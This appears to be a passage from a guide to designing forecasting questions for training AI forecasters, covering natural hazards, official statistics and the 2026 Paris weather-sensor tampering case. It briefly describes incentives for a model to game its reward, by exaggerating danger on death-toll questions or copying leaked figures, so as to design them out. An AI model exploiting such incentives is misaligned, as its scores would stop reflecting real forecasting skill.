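For frequent earthquakes, it makes more sense to ask whether the count will pass some number. Clustering matters more in these questions because a single aftershock sequence can add dozens of small earthquakes. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seismologists track 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or greater* (2026) reports a USGS count of 100 for one week in early July, and the USGS feed lists 157 for the week ending August 2. If earthquakes of this size were independent, a difference of about 16 between two weeks would be normal, and a difference of 57 would be very rare.

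### Volcanoes

Around 20 volcanoes are erupting on any given day, and the Smithsonian Institution's Global Volcanism Program keeps the worldwide record. Some, such as Stromboli in Italy, have erupted almost continuously for centuries, so the answer to whether they will erupt this month is almost certainly yes. Most others have been quiet for so long that the answer is almost always no. The useful questions are about the few volcanoes between these extremes, such as Kīlauea in Hawaii.

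Eruptions are easier to forecast than earthquakes because magma has to rise first. As it rises, it cracks rock, which causes small earthquakes, and it makes the ground swell and releases gas. Scientists monitoring a volcano closely can detect these signs days or weeks before an eruption. But the signs often fade without one, so a good forecast might be 30% rather than 90%.

A question about whether a volcano will erupt passes the screen, because nobody can start or stop an eruption. A question about whether lava will reach a town fails, because a forecast that it will gives people a reason to build a barrier. Icelandic crews built earth barriers that steered lava away from the town of Grindavík.

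### Astronomy

Astronomers can calculate the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, and the time of next year's to within seconds. Clock times for distant eclipses are less certain because the Earth's rotation slows irregularly. The correct forecast on an eclipse question is always 0% or 100%, so a model that already knows the calendar gets an almost perfect Brier score and can't do much better. These questions also make a training set look better than it is, because they improve the average score without testing judgement. Weather questions about eclipses, such as whether clouds will hide one from a particular city, are uncertain.

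The Sun itself is much less predictable. The Royal Observatory of Belgium publishes a daily sunspot number that combines counts from many observers. Each observer counts ten for every group of spots and one for every individual spot, then multiplies the total by a factor that adjusts for their telescope and eyesight. The number rises and falls over about 11 years, so it can be roughly forecast years ahead. It is also partly predictable over a few weeks, because the Sun turns once in about 27 days as seen from Earth, which brings long-lived groups back into view.

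Solar flares are sudden bursts of radiation from the magnetic fields around sunspots. US weather satellites measure their X-rays, and scientists class flares by peak strength, with X the strongest. Large, tangled sunspot groups produce the most flares, so a forecaster can estimate the chance of one in the next few days from the groups facing Earth. Flares cluster in time, as aftershocks do, because one active group can produce several within days. No one can affect a flare, and the satellites measuring it are tens of thousands of kilometres up, so questions about flares are among the hardest for a published forecast to influence.

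The answers to questions about new detections depend on people. The number of known planets outside the solar system goes up when a team publishes a discovery and the staff of NASA's archive add it. A forecast of the month's total could lead a team or an archivist to finish before or after the deadline, but they have little reason to do so, so the influence coefficient is small. A question about the number of planets is acceptable if the threshold isn't one that people want to celebrate. The number of rocket launches is a company's decision, so a question about it shouldn't enter the set just because it is filed under "space".

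In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. A mission like that takes years to prepare, so a forecast can't affect where an asteroid will be a month later.

### Wildfires

Wildfires look like other natural disasters, and prediction markets have treated them that way. High Country News reported in 2026 that Polymarket listed almost 20 questions about the Palisades and Eaton fires while they burned in Los Angeles in January 2025. Examples included how many acres would burn by Friday and whether the fire would reach Santa Monica by Sunday. People bet about $1.2 million on these questions. The fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings.

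One person can light a wildfire or help it spread within minutes, which isn't true of a hurricane or a heatwave. In an interview on OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026), the reporter Kylie Mohr said betting on wildfires creates an incentive for arson and makes insider trading possible, since firefighters know things about a fire that the public doesn't. The US Forest Service also warned that tying money to wildfires could encourage arson. In August 2026 nine US senators asked the CFTC, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Merkley (2026), whether it would prohibit wildfire contracts. Polymarket said, in a *Washington Post* story that Jewish World Review reposted, that it doesn't offer them to US consumers, although its international site offers them.

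There is little evidence that betting causes fires. Neither High Country News nor the senators' letter describes a fire that someone lit to win a bet. The closest thing to a precedent is in Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires*, which cites a retired Los Angeles County arson investigator's finding that some arsonists set fires near the casinos they visited. But people, whatever their reasons, caused 56% of Oregon's fires in 2026, according to the same article.

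A forecast can also affect a wildfire without any betting. Fire agencies send crews and aircraft where they expect a fire to spread, so an alarming forecast can lead them to put it out sooner. California's fire agency runs its own computer model of a fire's spread whenever it processes an emergency call about a wildfire. It told High Country News that it doesn't use prediction markets, but it might take an AI forecaster with a good record more seriously. Arson and firefighting change the answer in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much, so a developer should reject questions about the size or spread of a fire.

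Questions about broad totals are somewhat safer. The United States has more than 50,000 wildfires a year, so one arsonist barely changes the count. Area burned is a worse choice because a few very large fires account for much of it.

### Earthquakes that people cause

Oklahoma had 41 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2010 and 888 in 2015, nearly seven times as many as California that year, according to USGS counts. Seismologists attribute most of the rise to wastewater that the oil and gas industry pumps deep underground. The water raises the pressure inside old faults, which reduces the force clamping the two sides together and lets them slip. The number of earthquakes fell after regulators ordered companies to inject less.

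A forecast can therefore affect Oklahoma's earthquakes by persuading regulators or companies to reduce pumping. Underground pressure can stay high for months after pumping slows, so a forecast probably has little effect on earthquakes in the next week but could affect those in the next year. Gas extraction and mining also cause small earthquakes elsewhere, including in the Netherlands and Poland.

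Developers can avoid this problem by asking about large earthquakes worldwide, such as those of magnitude 7 or above. The largest earthquake in Oklahoma's injection areas had a magnitude of 5.8, far below that threshold. Nuclear tests can register higher, as North Korea's did in 2017 at 6.3, but USGS labels explosions separately, so a question can exclude them.

### Cloud seeding

Aircraft or ground generators can release particles of silver iodide into clouds that contain liquid water below its freezing point. The droplets freeze onto the particles, grow heavy and fall as snow or rain. Estimates of the extra precipitation range from zero to about 20%, and the method doesn't work in a clear sky.

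Cloud-seeding operators use forecasts to decide when to seed, so a forecast of snow makes seeding more likely, and seeding makes snow slightly more likely. Suppose that raising the forecast from 0% to 100% increases the chance of seeding by 50 percentage points, and that seeding increases the chance of passing the question's snowfall threshold by 4 points. The influence coefficient is then 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, which is below the 0.05 ceiling but about 200 times the figure for tampering with a thermometer. The simplest solution is to leave out rain and snow questions for places with seeding programmes, many of which are in the mountains of the western United States. Temperature questions for the same stations can stay.

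### Harm and physical magnitude

People can affect how much harm a natural event does even when they can't affect the event itself. A forecast that a hurricane will kill hundreds may persuade a city to evacuate, and far fewer people then die. The influence coefficient is negative, so a forecaster whose reward depends on the death toll gains by exaggerating the danger, like the hospital model that overstates the risk of readmission.

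Deaths also depend heavily on where an event happens. In 2007 there were 18 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, including four of magnitude 8 or more, and USGS estimates that earthquakes killed 708 people that year. In 2010 there were 24 of magnitude 7 or more, and USGS estimates 226,050 deaths, most of them from one earthquake in Haiti. A question about deaths tests knowledge of buildings, emergency services and record-keeping as much as knowledge of earthquakes.

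A developer can often move a question into the insulated class by asking about the physical event that does the harm.

| Question about harm | How a forecast could change the answer | Insulated version |
|---|---|---|
| Will the hurricane kill more than 50 people? | Evacuation | Will the named airport station record a gust above 75 mph? |
| Will earthquakes kill more than 1,000 people this quarter? | Preparation and rescue | Will the USGS catalogue list a magnitude 7.5 earthquake this quarter? |
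| Will this week's heat kill more than 500 people in Spain? | Public warnings | Will the Seville airport station reach 42°C this week? |
| Will the fire burn more than 20,000 acres? | Firefighting or arson | Will the nearest weather station record a gust above 60 mph? |
| Will a solar storm cause a power cut? | Grid operators reduce the load | Will the Sun produce an X-class flare? |

The new version can't replace the old one for somebody who needs to know how many people will die. The wind gust in the fourth row is little help in predicting how many acres will burn if the fire crews arrive early. The new version suits training, though, because the model can't earn a better score by frightening or reassuring people.

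### Official outlooks

Some questions that mention the weather are about what forecasters will publish. One example is "Which temperature category will the US Climate Prediction Center assign to New Mexico in its September outlook?" The outlook is a map of where temperatures are likely to be above or below normal, which the Center's forecasters draw after comparing several models. If they also gave a respected AI forecast a tenth of the weight, the influence coefficient would be about 0.1, twice the suggested ceiling.

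The model would also be rewarded for predicting what the Center's staff will think rather than the weather, so it could earn a good score even if New Mexico then had an unusually cold September. A better question is whether the state's average September temperature, as the agency later calculates it from station records, will be above the 1991–2020 average.

The same problem affects questions about volcano alert levels, the number of tornado warnings and the official probability of a solar flare, because people decide all three. It can also affect questions that seem to be about measurements. When a hurricane is far from land and no aircraft is flying through it, forecasters estimate its wind speed largely from satellite images. A question about the storm's category in the next official bulletin therefore depends on their judgement, especially if the wind speed is close to the boundary between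 two categories. A similar question about the pressure reading from a named buoy in the storm's path would not depend on their judgement.

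## Scheduled scientific measurements and official statistics

Scientific agencies publish many measurements on a fixed calendar, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air and the area of the Arctic covered by sea ice. Governments publish figures on births, unemployment and inflation in much the same way. These series suit training because one template can produce a new question every month, and decades of past values show what is normal. A published forecast can barely affect most of the scientific measurements. Whether it can affect an official statistic often depends on whether the period the statistic describes has already ended.

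### Seasonal cycle, trend and residual

Forecasters usually split a value in a scientific series into a trend (the slow change over years), a seasonal cycle (the pattern that repeats every year), and a residual (whatever remains, which is mostly weather).

Carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii peaks in May, falls while plants in the northern hemisphere grow, and rises again when they die back in the autumn. The 2026 peak was 432 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*. By July the monthly average had fallen to 429.12 ppm, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*. That drop of about 3 ppm in two months is larger than the rise in a typical year, so a forecaster who ignored the season would often get the direction of change wrong.

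NOAA removes the seasonal cycle from its carbon dioxide measurements by averaging the cycle over seven neighbouring years and subtracting the result. A forecaster can do nearly as well by comparing a month with the same month a year earlier. July 2025 averaged 427.87 ppm, and the level rose by 1.25 ppm over the year.

#### A worked question

Suppose a developer asks in December 2026: "Will NOAA's monthly average for Mauna Loa in July 2027 be above 432.5 ppm?"

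1. Start from July 2026, at 429.12 ppm. Using the same month takes care of the season.
2. Estimate the rise over the next year. Repeating last year's 1.25 ppm would give 430.37, well below the threshold.
3. Adjust for El Niño. Its opposite, La Niña, strengthens the natural processes that absorb carbon dioxide, which is why the Met Office's *Atmospheric carbon dioxide rise to remain too fast* (2026) expected a temporary slowdown this year. A very strong El Niño is now under way. In 2016 and 2024, which followed the start of strong El Niños, the annual average rose by about 3.5 ppm. A rise of 3.4 ppm would take July 2027 to 432.52.
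4. Allow for error. If the estimate is typically off by 0.7 ppm and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing 432.5 is 51%.

A forecaster who repeated last year's rise would put the chance near zero. If the true chance is 51%, that forecast would have a Brier score about 0.26 worse on average than a forecast of 51%, so forecasters who know how the Pacific affects the air can do better on this question.

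A forecast of July's carbon dioxide level can hardly change whether it passes the threshold. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 1 ppm of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so stopping all emissions for a month would lower the level by about 0.4 ppm at most. A 10% cut for a month, which no such forecast is going to cause, would lower the level by 0.04 ppm and the chance of passing the threshold by about two percentage points.

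A volcanic eruption stopped the Mauna Loa measurements in November 2022, and NOAA used a site about 21 miles away until July 2023. Scientific American (2026) reported that the observatory also faces a possible funding cut. The question should therefore say whether measurements from a substitute site count. NOAA also treats the latest year of data as preliminary, so the question should specify that the first published value will be used.

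### Sea ice and the trouble with records

Sea-ice extent is the area of ocean with a meaningful amount of ice on it, which satellites measure every day. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) put the 2026 Arctic minimum at 4.60 million square kilometres, on September 12.

The long-term trend is harder to use for forecasting Arctic sea ice than for forecasting carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, calculates that the typical minimum has fallen 34% since the early 1980s but finds no significant trend since 2007. A model that extended the long decline would forecast too little ice. Individual years also vary widely around the trend. In 2026, ice extent tracked the record-low year of 2012 until August, but the minimum ended up far from a record. NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026) describes how the Arctic Ocean stayed cool and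 stormy from August on, while the rest of the world was close to record heat.

Questions about rank are risky because sources rank the same year differently. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) groups 2026 with 2008, 2010 and 2025, while Thoman, using NSIDC's own data, calls it a tie for eleventh. Sources also disagree about the winter maximum, which was 14.29 million square kilometres in 2026 and 14.31 million in 2025. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) calls this a tie because NSIDC treats values within 40,000 square kilometres as equal, but The Watchers' *NASA and JAXA data show another record-low Arctic winter sea-ice season* (2026) reports an outright record low in Japan's data.

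A question should therefore ask whether the extent will be below a stated number in a named dataset, not whether it will be the "lowest on record". Datasets can differ even on a single year's minimum. The U.S. National Ice Center's *Arctic Sea Ice at Minimum and Maximum Extents (2025–2026)* (2026) gives the 2025 minimum as 4.86 million square kilometres, while NSIDC gives about 4.60 million. The question should also name the data file rather than the accompanying article, because NSIDC paused its monthly articles and resumed them only in September 2026.

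### Global temperature

Several groups estimate the average temperature of the Earth's surface each month and publish it as an anomaly, the difference from the average over a baseline period. NASA uses 1951–1980 as its baseline, while NOAA uses the whole 20th century. NOAA's *Monitoring Global Temperature and Precipitation in October 2026* (2026) reports that October 2026 was 1.43°C above average, the largest anomaly for any month since 1850. The same month has a different anomaly in NASA's series, so a question that sets a temperature threshold needs to name its source.

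The answer to a forecasting question can depend on which dataset is used to resolve it. In Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran one statistical model on six datasets to estimate the chance that 2026 would be the warmest year. In August the model gave about 65% for NASA's dataset and 9% for Japan's. The datasets mostly agree about how warm 2026 will be, but the 2024 record is higher in Japan's. By November the chances ranged from 97% in Berkeley Earth's dataset to under 20% in Europe's, according to Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*.

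NASA updates its figures around the 10th of each month and corrects earlier months as late reports arrive. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, used NASA's June 2026 figure to settle a multiple-choice question on July 27. A developer could ask the same question every month, with answer ranges set around the expected value. The previous month's anomaly is a good guide to that value because the ocean stores heat.

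### The El Niño index

NOAA's Climate Prediction Center measures El Niño with the Relative Oceanic Niño Index. The Center takes the sea-surface temperature anomaly in part of the central Pacific, subtracts the anomaly for the whole tropics, rescales the result and averages it over three months. The value for August to October 2026 was 2.0°C, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026).

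These questions get easier as time passes because they are about a three-month average. In October the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83% chance that the October–December value would reach 2.5°C, which would be higher than in any El Niño since 1950. In November the Center cut that to about 60%. Suppose October is 2.5 and November is 2.4. December then needs to be 2.6 for the average to reach exactly 2.5, but only 2.45 if the question uses the published figure and the Center rounds to one decimal place. Question writers should specify whether they mean the exact average or the published one.

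People cannot warm the Pacific in response to a forecast, so a published forecast is as unlikely to affect the index itself as it is to affect an earthquake count. But a published forecast could influence whether the Center declares an El Niño, just as it could influence the Center's seasonal outlook, because a declaration also requires the Center to forecast that the warming will last for three months.

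### What a fixed method protects

Government statisticians usually follow a published method that sets out which shops or households to sample, which questions to ask and how to combine the replies, so no single person chooses the number. This removes most of the ways a published forecast could affect how the number is measured or published.

A forecast can still affect an official statistic if the people whose behaviour is being counted respond to the forecast. For example, US Customs and Border Protection publishes the weight of drugs it seizes, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the July 2025 figure would reach 50,000 pounds. Even with a perfect count, the agency could change the answer by searching more vehicles.

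Inflation is the best-known case of a forecast affecting the statistic it predicts. A forecast of higher inflation may lead firms to raise their prices early and workers to ask for higher pay. A central bank may respond to the same forecast by raising interest rates, which pushes inflation back down.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the horizon. Consider a question about whether inflation will exceed 3% a year from now. Suppose that a forecast of 100% instead of 0% raises expected inflation by 2 points, and that firms and workers pass on a fifth of any such change to actual inflation over the year. Actual inflation then rises by 0.4 points. If a good inflation forecast is typically off by 1 point and the odds of exceeding 3% are close to even, this raises the chance of a "yes" by about 16 percentage points. That is an influence coefficient of 0.16, about three times the suggested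 ceiling of 0.05.

For next month's annual inflation rate, the same forecast might move expectations by only 0.2 points, and firms have one month to act instead of twelve. Actual inflation would then change by about 0.003 points. With a typical forecast error of 0.1 points, the influence coefficient is about 0.01. Eleven of the twelve months in the annual rate have already happened, which also limits how much anyone can change it. These inputs are guesses, and the central bank's response could cancel some of the effect, but the gap between the two horizons would remain even if the inputs were quite different.

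The table ranks common statistics from most to least insulated. The ratings are judgements for a large country, made before the period has begun.

| Statistic | How a forecast could change the count | Influence on next month's figure | Influence on a figure a year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | Couples decide whether to have a child | Almost none, since the mothers are already pregnant | Small |
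| Deaths from all causes | Warnings and vaccination | Small, but larger in an epidemic or heatwave | Small |
| All prescriptions | Patients stock up, or doctors prescribe differently | Small | Small |
| Prescriptions of one drug | Patients and pharmacies hoard it if they expect a shortage | Possibly above the ceiling | Uncertain |
| Unemployment | Employers delay hiring if they expect a recession | Small | Possibly above the ceiling |
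| Inflation | Firms, workers and central banks react | Small | Probably above the ceiling |

A count for one week can be much easier to influence than a count for a year, because people can change when events happen. In 2004 Australia announced a payment for babies born on or after July 1, and parents and doctors put off about 1,000 births from late June to qualify.

### Closed reference periods

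If a statistic's reference period, the period it describes, has ended before anyone asks the question, a forecast cannot change what the statistic measures. A forecast published on August 5 cannot change what shops charged in July, so even inflation becomes an insulated question between the end of the month and the release. The forecast can affect only how officials record and publish what happened.

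Prescription counts in England are a good example. Pharmacies send their prescriptions to the NHS Business Services Authority to claim payment, and the Authority counts the items as it processes them. Consider a question asked in April 2026: "Did pharmacies in England dispense at least 2.5% more items from April 2025 to March 2026 than in the year before?" The year is over, so a forecast can't change how many items doctors prescribed. A pharmacy could send its paperwork late, but that would delay its own payment and barely affect the total.

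The threshold needs care, because an insulated question can still be too easy. The number of items rises in most years, so "more than last year" would nearly always resolve as "yes". Monthly figures also reveal much of the answer. If ten of the twelve months are already public and each of the other two is uncertain by 2%, the annual total is uncertain by only about 0.24%, so the threshold must lie within about a quarter of a percent of the expected total to leave real doubt.

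The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the EU would import at least 19 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in the second half of 2025, and settled the question as "no" on January 26, 2026. Anyone forecasting in January was estimating imports that had already happened, but a forecast made the previous August could in principle have influenced governments or gas buyers. Whether a forecast could affect the outcome can therefore depend on when it was made, so a training set should record the date of every forecast.

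Some agencies count deaths by the date of registration rather than the date of death, so people can still affect a week's figure after the deaths have occurred. The number of deaths registered this week depends on how quickly families and registrars act, and a public holiday can lower it. A question about deaths that occurred last week avoids this problem if it sets a deadline for late registrations.

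### What can go wrong at publication

A closed period still leaves the publication route, and events since 2025 have tested it in the United States.

#### Political pressure

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles US jobs and inflation figures, reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and, without giving evidence, accused her of rigging the figures. The commissioner doesn't calculate the figures, so replacing her wouldn't easily change them. But the dismissal gave future officials a reason to fear publishing bad news.

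In 2007 Argentina's government replaced staff at the national statistics institute, and for years afterwards the official inflation rate was less than half of independent estimates.

A forecast could add to the pressure to tamper with official statistics by making a weak figure look worse by comparison. The effect is probably tiny. If a forecast of 100% instead of 0% raised the chance of tampering by 1 in 1,000, the influence coefficient would be at most 0.001. The larger problem is that a model trained on doctored figures learns to predict what officials want to publish. Developers should compare politically important series with independent ones, such as private price indexes, and stop using any that diverge without a good explanation. Statistics on births and prescriptions attract far less political attention than jobs figures.

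#### Missing releases

During the US government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped most of its data collection. It never published an unemployment rate for October, which left the first gap in that monthly series since it began in 1948. It also never published a normal consumer price index for October. Other releases were only delayed, such as the September jobs report, which was due on October 3 and came out on November 20.

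The gap also affected later figures. Annual inflation for November was 2.7%, while economists had expected about 3.1%. Many of them attributed part of the difference to how BLS had filled in missing October prices.

For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues generated 1,499 questions just as the shutdown began. An expert checked 100 of them and annulled one because the shutdown had halted data collection. The share annulled for this reason would be much higher in a set built mainly from US statistics.

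Each question should include a time limit for late releases and a rule for figures that are never published. With a 60-day limit, the question about September jobs could still have been resolved, and the question about October unemployment would have been void. A missing figure should not count as "no", because the model would learn to lower its forecasts whenever a shutdown looked likely.

#### Revisions

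BLS first reported that US employers added 139,000 jobs in May 2025, then raised the figure to 144,000, and in August cut it to 19,000. A question about whether employers added more than 100,000 jobs that month would have resolved "yes" in June and "no" in August.

Climate agencies also revise their figures. NOAA recalculates its whole temperature history every month (NOAA, 2026), so a later update could reverse a record set by a narrow margin.

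The simplest rule is to settle each question using the first published figure and save a copy of the page that day. This figure may be less accurate than the final one, but it arrives sooner and leaves nobody time to influence a revision. A developer who wants a more accurate figure can specify a later release, such as the third estimate of US jobs for a given month, but must then wait two more months for the reward.

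#### Changes of method

China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment in August 2023, after the rate had reached a record 21.3%. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method that left out students, and the rate was 14.9%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative later asked whether the official rate would fall below 15% in a report released by July 31, 2026, and the answer was yes. A model that took its base rate from the last year of figures under the old method would have given this a very low probability.

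Retiring one dataset can affect several series. In August 2026 the Climate Prediction Center switched its El Niño index to a new ocean temperature dataset because NOAA was retiring the old one. NASA's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)* also lists the old dataset as its source for the oceans, so the retirement could affect its global figures. In November 2025 NASA also warned that its land temperature data had been missing reports from various countries since August.

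A question should name the version of the dataset. If the agency replaces that version before the question resolves, the old version should still settle the question as long as the agency publishes it. The Climate Prediction Center, for example, provides tables for both versions of its index. If the old version is no longer available, the question should be void unless the threshold was far from any plausible value.

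#### Early access

Some people see official figures before the public does. The White House receives the US jobs report the afternoon before its release. On June 1, 2018, 69 minutes before the report came out, President Trump posted that he was looking forward to it, and traders took the post as a hint that the numbers were good. The UK's Office for National Statistics ended early access for ministers in July 2017.

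Early access to a figure doesn't change it, but if an insider places a bet or drops a hint, a model that searches the web can copy the leak and earn a high reward without forecasting anything. Forecasting should therefore close before anyone outside the agency receives the figure, which for the US jobs report means at least a full day before publication.

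## Writing questions whose measurement is hard to tamper with

A case in Paris in April 2026 weakens the assumption that tampering with a thermometer is a lot of trouble for little gain. The Dallas temperature question passed the screen partly because of that assumption.

### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket settled a daily contract on the highest temperature in Paris using an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport that belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that on April 6 the station's reading stayed at about 18°C all afternoon, then jumped to 22°C at around 7 pm.

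It happened again on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature reading peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, adding 3.1°C to the day's high. The humidity reading fell sharply at about the same time, as it would if someone warmed the air around the sensor.

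Long-shot bets won on both days. On April 6 one account made nearly $14,000. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports a stake of $735, but MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*, which summarises a Financial Times story, reports one below $30 at odds of 0.2%. The smaller stake fits those odds, since $28 at 0.2% pays $14,000. On April 15 another account bet $119 that the high would not be 18°C and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Bets on the two days' contracts totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual.

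### What is established and what is suspected

Nobody disputes the readings or the winning bets. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same spike, which is good evidence that the air over Paris didn't warm. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed the first jump and assumed the sensor was faulty, but changed their minds after the second. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police, citing the sensor data and "physical findings" on one instrument.

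Tampering is therefore the likely explanation, but the method and the culprit remain unknown. The popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer comes from online forums. It is plausible, since the meteorologist Ruben Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. The winner on April 15 had bet 20 times their usual amount and later deleted the account, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the winner heated the sensor or knew who did.

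The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was continuing (Claims Journal, *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You*, 2026). The bettors may be hard to trace because Polymarket did not verify the identity of its European users.

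In July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Its main reason was that the site promotes illegal gambling, but it also mentioned the weather bets. Polymarket (2026) has challenged the order, arguing that it had already blocked trading from France in November 2024.

### What the case means for a training set

A published forecast could barely affect the weather in Paris, but a question about the city's temperature depended on a single thermometer that a person could reach and tamper with.

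A forecast could affect this kind of tampering by changing the odds. A $28 bet on "yes" wins about $14,000 if the market puts "yes" at 0.2%, but about $530 at 5%. If traders follow a respected forecast, a confident "no" therefore makes it more profitable to force a "yes". The influence coefficient is then negative, but tampering is probably rare enough to keep its magnitude far below the suggested ceiling.

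Wrongly recorded answers are a more immediate problem. A model that gave a 1% chance to a high of 22°C on April 15 had forecast the weather well, but it would get a Brier score of 0.98 against the recorded answer, close to the worst possible. A few such cases won't ruin a set of thousands of questions, but they would be more common in a set copied from betting sites, where people have a reason to tamper.

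### How the markets responded

On April 19 Polymarket switched to the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport, but it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets, according to MyToken. Later contracts still depended on one thermometer. The rules for May 28, which Accrue reproduces, used the highest whole-degree reading for Le Bourget on the website Weather Underground. By August the rules also specified which of two figures on that website counted if they differed, according to the copy in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7*. This settles disputes about the website's figures but doesn't protect the sensor from tampering.

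Kalshi, a US prediction market, made a larger change. Its weather contracts used to settle on the National Weather Service's daily climate report for one named station, as *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) describes. In August 2026 it began using data from The Weather Company, which runs weather.com. The company draws on government observations and more than 400,000 personal weather stations. It compares each reading with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. Kalshi still writes and settles the contracts.

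This check would probably have caught the Paris spike, because no nearby station shared it. It would be less likely to catch tampering that shifted the reading by one degree, since neighbouring stations often differ by that much. One degree can decide a contract on a narrow temperature band.

The agreement also moves the measurement from a public agency to a company with a commercial interest in the exchange. The Weather Company shows Kalshi's odds to its users and may earn a fee when readers open an account through its links. There is no sign that this has affected any figure. Still, training set developers should prefer a source that publishes its raw readings, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. In the companies' announcement, The Weather Company says that a settlement value may come from one official station or from several sources, so developers can't tell how many thermometers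 were used just from knowing the supplier.

The headline of *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) calls weather markets "nearly impossible to insider trade". That is fair for the weather itself, since nobody has secret knowledge of tomorrow's temperature, whereas a drug company's staff may know a trial result before the public does.

Some people can have inside information about a weather reading. Anyone planning to heat a sensor knows roughly what it will show, and staff who process the data may see the final figure before it is published. The French regulator suspects that some people used inside information in their weather bets, according to *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026). Closing forecasts the day before the measurement prevents a model from copying a leaked reading, but it doesn't stop somebody from tampering the next day.

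### Combining several stations

A question is much harder to tamper with if its answer depends on several thermometers. Suppose five stations around a city would record highs of 17.8, 18.1, 18.4, 18.6 and 19.0°C, but someone heats the second by 5°C, so it reads 23.1°C.

- The maximum rises from 19.0 to 23.1°C, because it always follows the hottest reading.
- The mean rises from 18.4 to 19.4°C, because the extra 5°C is shared among five stations.
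- The median, the middle reading when all five are in order, rises from 18.4 to 18.6°C.

The median rises only to the next untampered reading, 18.6°C, and would stay there even if the person heated the sensor by 20°C, whereas the mean would rise by 4°C. Heating either of the two warmest stations instead would not have moved the median.

The table also shows what happens if someone heats two or three of the stations. The last column assumes that the developer set the threshold at the forecast value and that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1.1°C (2°F). Heating can only change a "no" to a "yes", so it can flip at most half of the answers.

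| Combined reading | Honest value | One station heated | Two heated | Three heated | Chance that heating one station flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 19.0°C | 23.1°C | 23.1°C | 23.4°C | 50% |
| Mean | 18.4°C | 19.4°C | 20.4°C | 21.4°C | 32% |
| Median | 18.4°C | 18.6°C | 19.0°C | 22.8°C | 7% |

To push the median well above the true temperature, someone would have to heat three of the five stations on the same day. This protection disappears if the stations share a weakness, such as a computer that processes all their data, so stations run by different organisations are safer.

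A gridded analysis such as ERA5 offers similar protection. It combines many observations, which limits the effect of any one thermometer, and it rejects those that are too far from its weather model's forecast.

### Averaging over time

A few minutes of heat can set the daily high temperature but will barely change the daily mean. If someone adds 5°C to a sensor for half an hour, the daily mean rises by about 0.1°C. On April 15 a similar burst raised the high by 3.1°C.

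Averaging also protected Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. Dai and colleagues counted 921 accounts as likely manipulators in the 79 days before the switch to an average price. These accounts made $7.4 million on the suspicious contracts in that period, and $8,000 in the same length of time after the switch. Luck could explain some of this drop of more than 99%, but hardly all of it. Traders also didn't seem to adapt by spreading their orders over the whole averaging window.

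### Rounding and the length of a day

A source may round its figures more than once. *Kalshi Weather Settlement Research* (2026), a set of notes by an anonymous trader, gives an example from US airport stations.

In an example from *Kalshi Weather Settlement Research*, a sensor measures 71.3°F and the system rounds this to 71°F. The system then converts 71°F to 21.67°C, rounds to 22°C, and converts back to 71.6°F, which a website displays as 72°F. The official daily report uses Fahrenheit throughout and gives 71°F. A question about whether the high will reach 72°F could therefore resolve either way, depending on which page the developer checks.

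Developers can avoid this by choosing a source that reports tenths of a degree and naming the exact file. They can also void the question when the final value is very close to the threshold. In the five-station example, a margin of 0.2°C on either side would void the question instead of letting its answer flip.

A question also needs to define the day it covers. The US daily climate report uses standard time all year, so in summer its day runs from 1 am to 1 am daylight time. A reading at 12:30 am in July therefore counts toward the previous day.

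### Money on the same reading

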